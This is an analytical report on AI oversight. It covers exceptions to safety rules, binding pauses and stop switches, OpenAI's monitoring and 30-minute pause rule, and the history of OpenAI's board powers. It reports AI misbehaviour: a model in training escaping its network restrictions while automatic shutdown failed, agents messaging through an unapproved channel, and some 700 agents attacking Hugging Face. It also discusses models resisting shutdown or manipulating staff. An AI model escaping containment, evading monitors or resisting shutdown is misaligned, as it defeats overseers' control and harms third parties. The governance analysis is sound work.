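The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. Yet in August 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images.

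Foam strikes breached the shuttle's rules, but they became a standing exemption without anyone granting one or deciding that the shuttle could fly safely with foam hitting it. Engineers treated early strikes as serious, but the shuttles kept coming home, and managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the booster rockets. Managers asked for an investigation but let its deadline slip until after the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's.

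NASA had also accumulated formal waivers. The investigators counted 4,222 shuttle components in the most critical categories, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77 per cent, usually because it could not redesign or replace the part. Many of these waivers may have been reasonable, since no one can build a spacecraft with a backup for every part. But NASA had left more than 36 per cent of them unreviewed for ten years, so it could not know whether the original reasons still held.

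Managers were also under schedule pressure. NASA's leaders had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver counting down to that date. The investigators thought this pressure may have influenced the decision to keep flying after the October strike. The shuttle programme could waive its own technical requirements but was also responsible for meeting the schedule and budget, so a manager who refused a waiver would have had to explain the delay.

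The investigators recommended giving that power to an independent technical authority, which would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be "the sole waiver-granting authority for all technical standards". It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, which matters because nobody asks for a waiver for something they have classed as normal. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

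NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer, who appointed experts to approve waivers in their own fields. Within about two years, NASA replaced it with a broader system in which engineering, safety and medical authorities work alongside projects but have separate reporting lines and funding. Project managers still accept residual risk, but they need these authorities' formal agreement, and disagreements go up both reporting lines to the head of the agency.

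One such disagreement reached NASA's head, Michael Griffin, in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Griffin decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, an option Columbia's crew had lacked. Discovery flew safely that July, though one safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right. Unlike the managers before Columbia's last flight, he knew which risk he was accepting and who disagreed.

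The Pentagon has lately moved in the opposite direction for most of its drones. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) puts one manager in charge of developing, buying and fielding them, along with autonomy and swarming software. The manager also sets their safety certification standards, serves as the main technical authority, and may halt the fielding of any system. This could be faster than the old arrangement and would make one person clearly accountable. But a manager who is late delivering drones could revise the standard instead of seeking a waiver.

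### OpenAI's rule for a rival's release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework, contains an unusual exception. It covers what happens if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own safeguards in that area on three conditions:

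- OpenAI judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

A serious argument supports the rule. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent few attacks but still block honest questions from biologists and security staff. Customers might also move to the less careful company.

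The argument depends on how easily attackers can switch. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 80 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 81 per cent and still be more protective than the rival, although 19 dangerous requests in 100 would succeed instead of 1. This would do little harm if every attacker already uses the rival's model, but the damage could be large if many know only ChatGPT or if the rival's model is harder to use. Other developers with the same rule could also drop to just above 80 per cent, so the least careful company would in effect set the standard for all of them.

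OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and makes the decision, which the board may reverse. No outsider has to agree that the rival's safeguards are worse or that the added risk is small, though public notice gives outsiders a chance to object. The rule sets no expiry date, so OpenAI need not restore its safeguards if the rival later improves its own or withdraws the model.

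The standard for safeguards may also fall without OpenAI invoking the exception or announcing anything. The advisory group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, so a rival's careless release could lower what counts as sufficient.

These terms are from the version dated 15 April 2025 and may change. OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, and its leadership can change the rule through the same process of recommendation and decision.

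### What a sound exception needs

The person who grants an exception should not be responsible for the project's deadline or budget. At the insurer, that rules out the head of claims and points to the chief risk officer. But an outsider knows less about the work and may refuse sensible requests or approve whatever the experts say. NASA's later arrangement deals with this by keeping the independent engineers close to projects. If the chief executive overrules a decision on an exception, that should be recorded, as it was with Griffin.

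The grounds for an exception should be in writing before it starts, and they need to include the rule, the system, the reason and the extra harm the granter expects. "Operational need" is too vague a reason because it would fit every request. The head of claims might instead write that eight handlers are ill, that re-checking every refusal would delay decisions by three weeks, and that skipping the checks for a week would cause about 115 more wrongful refusals. The chief risk officer could then ask whether agency staff would cost less than the £230,000 of harm to customers.

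An exception should also come with a substitute safeguard, because the harm the rule was meant to prevent can still happen. For example, if the handlers cannot re-check every refusal, they could re-check those above £1,000 and tell everyone else how to get a quick review. If no substitute is good enough, the remaining options are to follow the rule or pause the system.

Every exception should end on a fixed date unless someone makes a fresh case for it. The year allowed in the White House's vendor rule seems long for an AI system. For the insurer, 30 days would be more sensible, and a change to the model should end the exception early, just as it reopens a risk acceptance. Each renewal should be harder to get than the last. If a department asks for the same exception a fourth time, either the rule is probably bad or the budget is too small, and the board should openly change one of them.

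Finally, the board should be told how many exceptions are in force, which rules they affect, how old they are and how much harm they add up to. The total alone can mislead, since one exception for the claims agent could matter more than 50 for spell-checkers. Directors should also be wary of making a low number a target, because staff can reach it by not requesting exceptions. Spot checks for unrecorded breaches help detect this. If auditors find 30 breaches in a year with two exceptions, the procedure is probably too slow or too frightening to use.

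### When an exception cannot wait

Rules written for ordinary weeks can do harm in an emergency. Suppose a storm brings the insurer 60,000 claims, and handlers must decide all of them because the agent has not passed its storm test. If 40 handlers each decide 25 claims a day, the last customer waits 60 working days. The chief risk officer could let the agent pay storm claims of up to £1,000 for 30 days, but not refuse any. If the agent paid 24,000 claims this way, the handlers could finish the rest in 36 working days. If 3 per cent of those payments were wrong, at an average of £600 each, the insurer, rather than its customers, would lose about £432,000.

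The military case is stronger, because a late approval can lead to deaths. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on defences against enemy drones that Hegseth signed in September 2026. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. These are sensible ways to save time without dropping the checks.

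The memo also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. That stops officials from blocking a useful system by not responding, but if approvals need less explanation than refusals, a busy official has a reason to approve. A fairer procedure would require a few written sentences for either decision. It would also let officials tighten the rules as well as relax them, as OpenAI's framework does with its fast track for urgent new evidence that a model is dangerous.

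Someone has to be available to decide, so the insurer could let a duty executive grant an exception on a Saturday night. The exception would lapse after 72 hours unless the chief risk officer confirmed it. The short limit matters because urgency is easy to claim and tends to last. The Pentagon's January memo makes the emergency standard the ordinary one by telling staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" without setting an end date.

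Granting an exception quickly is also easier to justify when the organisation can undo a mistake, as the insurer can by writing off a wrong payment. A frontier developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) under a three-day exception cannot take them back when the exception expires. Where a release cannot be undone, an emergency procedure should allow the organisation to restrict a system quickly but not to release one.

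## Who can order a pause, and what makes it binding?

A company can give an executive the authority to pause its AI and still be unable to stop it. Suppose a vendor updates the language model inside the British insurer's claims agent on a Friday evening, and by Saturday morning the agent is refusing three times as many claims as usual. The duty manager sees the figures but can't order a pause, and the chief operating officer, who can, is on a long flight. Only the vendor can switch the agent off, and its support desk accepts that instruction from only one person at the insurer, who does not work weekends, so the agent runs until Monday.

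### Five things an organisation can stop

Whoever orders a pause also has to specify what should stop, because other activities may carry on.

| What stops | Who can usually stop it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The engineers running it, the head of research or the chief executive | Other runs, and staff use of earlier versions of the model |
| A release | The executive who would otherwise approve it, or the board | Training and internal use |
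| Internal use | The head of research or of security | Training, and customers' use of released models |
| A live system | The executive in charge of that business area or of technology, the vendor, and sometimes a regulator or court | Letters, payments and refusals already on their way to customers |
| A purchase | Before signing, the finance chief or head of purchasing. Afterwards, whoever may suspend or end the contract | Free tools, and AI features in existing contracts |

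In August 2026 OpenAI used two of these powers at once. After its tests could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the company slowed the model's release and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A narrower pause can be enough when the company finds the problem early. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of another model, which a limited number of staff were using under monitoring. The model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

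### Seven parts of a binding pause

A pause that people must obey, and that works, has seven parts. The lack of any one of them can defeat it.

| Part | At the insurer | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent refuses more than 30 per cent of claims in a day, against a normal 20 per cent. | Staff debate whether the figures are bad enough while the refusals go out. |
| Named holder and deputy | The chief risk officer, then the duty executive | Nobody can decide while the holder is on a flight. |
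| Duty to obey | IT staff stop the agent first and raise objections afterwards. | The head of claims asks IT to wait until Monday, and IT waits. |
| Technical means | A switch that cuts the agent's access to the insurer's claims system | The order goes to a vendor's support desk. |
| Safe fallback | Handlers take over the agent's claims. | Claims pile up, and managers turn the agent back on to clear them. |
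| Protection from reprisal | Only the board's risk committee may discipline the holder over a pause. | The first person to order a pause misses a promotion, and the next one waits for certainty. |
| Restart rule | The agent passes a new test, and the chief risk officer signs. | The head of claims restarts the agent with the fault still in it. |

The trigger should be in writing before anything goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to the rule that stops trading on stock exchanges at a level set when everyone was calm. But whoever defines and measures a fixed trigger can affect whether it is reached. The head of claims could keep the refusal rate below 30 per cent by relabelling some refusals as "requests for further information". The insurer would need someone else to count refusals, and the chief risk officer would need the power to pause on judgement alone when the agent fails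 in a way nobody predicted.

The technical means to order a pause can be missing even when everyone believes they are in place. OpenAI sells access to its models to businesses, which might include the vendor of the claims agent, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains how the company watches that traffic for models acting against instructions. For some types of request, the monitoring can block the model from continuing. For others, it can alert the customer but not stop the conversation, and it does not cover a third type. A developer's choice of request type, probably made for convenience, could therefore leave the insurer with an alert but no way to stop the agent.

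A switch outside the model also matters because a model might resist an order to stop. Microsoft's draft code of conduct and Anthropic's published rules both forbid their models from resisting shutdown. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, this does not settle who holds the switch or who decides to use it.

They also argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". Brown recommends that boards rehearse AI incidents, including the escalation triggers and the committee's decisions. The insurer could also switch the agent off without warning on a quiet day and time how long the handlers take to receive the claims. A tabletop rehearsal would probably not reveal that the vendor's contact list was out of date.

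### Stopping the line

Long before AI, factories gave junior staff the power to stop work. On a Toyota production line, any worker who suspects a fault can pull the andon cord, and nobody may punish them for it. The first pull usually summons a team leader, and the line stops unless the leader fixes the problem before the car leaves that station.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends similar powers for a hypothetical US government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The paper also draws on stop-work authority, a common safety rule in construction and manufacturing that lets employees refuse to work in hazardous conditions without fear of retaliation. Airlines similarly train junior crew members to speak up, because failures to warn superiors have often contributed to accidents.

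Hastings-Woodhouse calls such authority common and effective but gives no figures on how often workers pull the cord or stop a job. Figures would help, because workers who never use the authority may be afraid to. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that frequent stops may mean either that staff are vigilant or that the work reaching them is poor, so the reasons for the stops are more informative than the number.

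The legal protection is narrower than the factory practice. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld protection for workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this protection covers refusing one's own duties, not halting a whole project. It also concerns danger to workers, so it would not help a claims handler who stopped the agent to protect customers. The insurer would have to protect that employee through its own rules.

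A claims handler also sees less than a worker on a car line. The worker can see that a door is badly fitted, but one strange refusal looks like an ordinary mistake, and the handler might need to see a hundred to recognise a fault. If the insurer wants handlers to be able to stop the agent, it should show them the agent's daily refusal rate.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced a stricter procedure in August 2026, along with a two-week pause in some of its training. Automated monitors are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior by a model. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

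The rule applies wherever OpenAI requires this monitoring, which for Astra means all use with tools. Even if everyone followed the procedure, up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause, which is a long time for an agent already inside another company's network.

The rule's main strength is that uncertainty leads to a stop, so an engineer does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or find an executive willing to delay an expensive run. The rule is weaker on who decides, because OpenAI assigns the job to three teams and did not specify in its announcement who has the final say if the research team thinks the alert is false and the security team disagrees. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes an immediate, required pause, while OpenAI says only that the teams are "expected" to act.

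A month later the procedure failed for a more basic reason. On 20 September a model in training got past its network restrictions. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30 minutes ran from the alert, the stop came about two hours late.

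OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (testing in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the company had improved its shutdown systems.

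These restart conditions were useful because the tests could have failed, and at first they did. But OpenAI both wrote the conditions and judged whether it had met them. The insurer would have the same weakness if the head of claims, who wants the agent back, chose and marked the test.

### A pause that any employee can start

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run at once if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. The employee would tell a designated contact, the only other person needed to carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

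Keeping the run paused would require increasingly senior approval. Within an hour, the employee might have to send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision to extend the pause or resume training. Before a restart, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

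The proposal sensibly lets a junior engineer halt work before a manager has read the message, but not hold up the project for a week alone. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a spy or saboteur could misuse this power, and considers letting staff only request a pause, which the risk team would have to review quickly. She prefers the immediate halt because no one knows how fast a loss of control might unfold. An hour's interruption would do little harm compared with a loss of control, although a saboteur could start a new one every day unless the project limited repeat pauses by the same person.

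It is less clear what happens if the senior people do not reply. If a longer pause needs their approval, it could lapse after an hour because the official who could extend it was asleep. The run should stay off, however, if a restart needs a safety case and the board has not yet seen one. The project would have to choose between these readings, and the second is safer for a system that might do irreversible harm.

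The proposal assumes a single government project, whose leaders can set one standard for pausing without worrying about a domestic competitor. A private developer could copy the procedure for the first hour almost unchanged, since such a short pause would hardly affect its competitive position, but it would need a different arrangement for the final decision. In the proposal, Congress gives the board its legal authority, and the US president can also order an immediate halt. At a company, the final decision would usually return to a board or chief executive with a commercial interest in resuming.

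### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make part of this arrangement compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that set prices for life and health insurance. Under Article 14, companies that build such a system must design it so that its overseers can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

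Deployers will also have to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, and they must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. An insurer that suspected its pricing system of illegal discrimination would have to suspend it even if the pause was expensive. However, the deployer is the first to judge whether it has such a reason, so a company that avoids looking for faults may be slow to find a reason to stop.

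The EU AI Act covers the technical means of pausing a system and partly covers what triggers a pause and who can order one. Article 26 does not require a deputy for that person or specify what a deployer must show before restarting the system. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, but an employee who orders a pause might have to argue that doing so counted as reporting a breach.

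These duties do not apply yet. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU amendments that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

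The claims agent would probably fall outside these duties even after 2027, because it decides household and travel claims and does not price life or health insurance. The insurer would have to voluntarily adopt a duty to suspend, or put one in its contract with the vendor.

### When a pause is worth its cost

On Saturday morning, the insurer's chief risk officer sees the rise in refusals but does not know the cause. A storm might have brought in many claims that the policies exclude. Or the update might have damaged the agent, in which case, even after the handlers' checks, about 2,500 customers a week would wrongly lose £2,000 each, a total of £5 million a week.

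Pausing for a week costs £200,000. About £46,000 of that is harm to customers from the handlers' extra mistakes. The rest pays for agency staff and covers the hardship that slower payments cause. If the pause prevents all the harm from a real fault, it is worth ordering when:

chance of a real fault × £5 million > £200,000

chance of a real fault > 4%

The officer can therefore justify a pause without thinking that the agent is probably broken. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it is broken, continuing for a week has an expected cost of £500,000, two and a half times the cost of pausing.

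The threshold would rise to 8 per cent if the insurer could later undo half the harm by finding and repaying the customers. A fixed switching cost would make very short pauses harder to justify. If every switch to handlers and back cost an extra £50,000, a one-day pause would cost about £79,000 and could prevent about £714,000 of harm, so the chance of a fault would have to exceed 11 per cent to justify it. For a week-long pause, the threshold would be 5 per cent. A drill that makes switching cheaper therefore makes it reasonable to pause on weaker evidence.

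Pay can change the decision to pause. A head of claims might hold the pause authority and also earn a bonus for each claim the agent decides. Suppose a week's pause costs the head £10,000. If the agent keeps running and the fault is real, the head expects to lose £50,000 in bonus and future pay. On those figures, the head gains financially from a pause only if the chance of a real fault exceeds 20 per cent.

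| Chance of a real fault | Best for the insurer and its customers | Best for the head of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Continue | Continue |
| 10% | Pause | Continue |
| 25% | Pause | Pause |

The dangerous range is between 4 and 20 per cent, where the evidence is ambiguous and the head can sincerely believe it is too early to act. At 10 per cent, pausing costs the head £10,000 for certain, while continuing has an expected personal cost of £5,000. But continuing has an expected cost to the company and its customers that is £300,000 higher than that of pausing.

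The insurer could reduce the conflict by paying the bonus for correct decisions, whether the agent or a handler made them. Giving the pause authority to the chief risk officer, whose bonus does not depend on output, would be simpler. But an officer who loses nothing by pausing may do it too often, so the risk committee should review both the officer's pauses and the decisions not to pause.

The company as a whole has a similar conflict. If only one wrongly refused customer in ten complains and gets paid, a real fault costs the insurer £500,000 a week instead of £5 million. The pause costs it about £154,000, not counting the harm to customers. An executive who counted only the insurer's money would not pause until the chance of a fault passed 31 per cent.

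### False alarms and the harm of stopping

Most justified pauses may turn out to have been unnecessary. If the chief risk officer orders ten pauses, each when there is a 10 per cent chance of a real fault, about nine will be false alarms. Together the ten pauses cost £2 million and prevent an expected £5 million of harm. Colleagues will remember the nine false alarms, and the officer's reputation may suffer for decisions that were right on the evidence at the time. This is another reason to protect the person who holds the power to pause, and to record the estimated chance of a fault before anyone knows whether it is real.

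False alarms do harm beyond the immediate disruption. Engineers who are paged every night and find nothing will learn to explain alerts away, and under a rule like OpenAI's, a plausible explanation is all they need to avoid a pause. Raising the trigger threshold would reduce pages but let some real faults continue. It would be better to improve the monitor, or to start with a partial measure that causes little disruption and require stronger evidence for a complete stop.

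Stopping a useful service can also hurt people directly. The insurer receives about 7,700 claims a week, but its 40 handlers can decide only 5,000. Without agency staff, a four-week pause would leave almost 11,000 customers waiting. A pause could do more harm at a hospital that uses AI to move the scans of probable stroke patients to the front of the queue. If doctors went back to reading scans in order of arrival, some patients could suffer brain damage while they waited. A suspected fault affecting one scan in a thousand might do less harm than the pause.

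A partial pause often avoids this choice. The insurer could let the agent keep paying claims but not refuse any, as it might after a storm. The hospital could keep the AI's ordering and have a doctor quickly check every scan the AI had ranked low. These options have to exist before an emergency, because engineers cannot safely redesign a live system during one.

### Who prevails when people disagree

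The organisation also needs a rule for disagreements. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how each station answers in turn before a rocket launch, and one "no-go" is enough to hold the launch, whether or not the other stations agree.

Suppose five officers review each system independently. Each recognises a real danger 60 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a safe system 5 per cent of the time. If one objection is enough to order a pause, they stop about 99 per cent of dangerous systems but also 23 per cent of safe ones. If a majority must object, they stop about 68 per cent of dangerous systems and almost none of the safe ones. Real officers read the same reports and talk to each other, so they will often miss the same dangers, and allowing any one of them to order a pause will stop fewer than 99 per cent of dangerous systems.

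That trade is worth making when the harm would be irreparable. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of the board before a model could move to its next stage, for example from training to internal use, so a minority could hold it back. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a run would stop unless someone made the case for it. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, and a developer that fears its rivals will carry on has a reason to accept a weak one.

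Stopping by default is harder to defend when people rely on a service and the organisation can correct its mistakes. A single veto over the whole claims agent would let one nervous executive delay thousands of payments. The insurer could instead set different defaults for different decisions. If the chief risk officer and the head of claims disagreed, the agent would keep paying claims but stop refusing them. The risk committee would hear both executives within 48 hours, and if it had not decided by then, the agent would remain unable to refuse claims.

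## What happened when OpenAI's oversight powers were tested?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than to shareholders. Formally, they were freer to stop the business than almost any other board in the technology industry. Events since 2022 have tested that freedom several times, and the outcomes depended less on the directors' formal powers than on what they knew and who would cooperate with them.

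### GPT-4 in India

By late 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board with staff from both companies. The board had to review powerful new models before either company made them available to users. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing with some users in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that they had and said the board had approved the tests afterwards.

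No serious harm from the test is publicly known, but approval afterward could not have prevented any. The safety board had no way to stop Microsoft from using the model, because Microsoft already had a copy and ran Bing itself. The review could work only if Microsoft chose to wait for it.

OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by accident. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee mentioned it to a director who was leaving a six-hour board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not raised it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, a director and policy researcher, asked for the evidence and found approval for only one. Much of this probably comes from people who had fallen out with Altman by the time they spoke to Hagey. If it is accurate, the directors could not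 rely on the chief executive to tell them whether a safety review had taken place, and they had no other regular source.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They were Toner; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

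Some examples emerged later. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder, challenging the company's turn towards profit. He said he had written a roughly 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He had taken much of its material from Mira Murati, the technology chief, and had not checked it with others.

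The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, since investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Yet Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

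The directors could remove the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. The right to make a decision gives a board little control if the people bound by it can take the work elsewhere. Microsoft already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while the same people built the same models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them.

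The board may also have used its power badly. It told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement and gave employees almost no reason to accept the decision. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some of them, though perhaps not enough. It is also doubtful that the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and reported in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The episode therefore shows how hard it is to dismiss a popular chief executive, but not whether staff would have rebelled over a narrower order, such as a three-month delay to a model.

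### A committee with a narrower power

In May 2024 the board created the Safety and Security Committee. Its first members included Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman's place on the committee could attract scrutiny, because Jan Leike had just resigned over what he saw as the company's neglect of safety. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

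The committee sits above both the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations, and the chief executive, who makes the decisions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group's members serve one-year terms, and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework's rules, meaning it cannot block a launch by withholding its advice.

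The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The company had first proposed ending the nonprofit's control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected. The company became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter), and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

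The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and Delaware secured nearly the same ones. The table compares these terms with the older Preparedness Framework.

| Who | Preparedness Framework | Terms with the attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | No role stated |
| Chief executive or designee | Decides, accepts residual risk and funds the safeguards | No separate role stated |
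| Safety and Security Committee | Sees how decisions are made, and can review them and demand reports | Has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and can halt a release |
| Company's board | Does not distinguish it from the nonprofit's board | Must consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's board | May reverse a decision | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them |

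The committee may halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Without this power, the company, which writes those thresholds, could argue that a model below them must go ahead. When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so they could not defend a hasty launch by pointing to lost revenue.

Both powers have limits. The duty binds the company's directors and the committee's members, but managers and engineers, whom the memorandum does not mention, make most decisions about how to test a model. The strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. The approval right seems to reach further, since it covers safety practices in both the development and deployment of models. Its exact scope is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract between the nonprofit and the company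 that defines it, though California's attorney general is entitled to a copy.

The nonprofit also shares one of its main powers, the right to dismiss the company's directors, though it alone can appoint them. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that the right to dismiss was not exclusive.

Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data before a final review had led to delays many other times. He said the company had not pushed back. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), though otherwise critical, quoted the testimony in a later report and called it encouraging.

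This is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real. It also suggests that a modest power can hold where a drastic one failed, since staff have little reason to threaten to resign over a short delay. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed, when, why or for how long. A request that the company accepts is also weak evidence of what would happen if it refused. A harder test would be a long delay to an important model just before OpenAI sold shares to the public, when most of the directors and employees would have a lot to lose.

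### The warnings before Hugging Face

Several warnings came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence, mostly from news coverage and OpenAI's reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | AI agents working on separate tasks exchange messages through a channel nobody had approved. A team notices in May but does not see what it means. |
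| 27 June | Staff responding to suspicious activity trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advise that stopping the evaluation "was not required". |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| Between 7 and 16 July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
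| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried it out. |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made it public. During these evaluations, OpenAI was not running the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It later tested the safeguards it had on its released products at the time, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that they would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's released models therefore had better protection than some of the models it was testing internally.

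The advice of 27 June was in effect a decision not to pause. Nobody has said publicly who gave it, who accepted it, or whether anyone senior knew. The responders may have had sensible reasons. Odd behaviour is common in tests designed to provoke it, so a warning that looks obvious in August may have looked like another strange log entry in June. OpenAI had a second chance to pause when the server crashed, but it treated the crash as a fault to repair and restarted the evaluations three days later.

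The committee's power to halt a release did not apply because OpenAI was not releasing anything. Its wider approval right might have covered the evaluations, but only if someone had told the committee about them, and it is still unknown whether anyone did. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the committee would oversee the review of the incident, but did not say what the committee had known beforehand.

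OpenAI's directors had faced a similar problem before, when they learned about the India test from an employee who mentioned it in passing. By 2026 they had a dedicated committee, a chair with access to the company's board papers and an agreement with two states, but these would make no difference if an incident team classified a break-out as non-urgent.

### The pause and the restart

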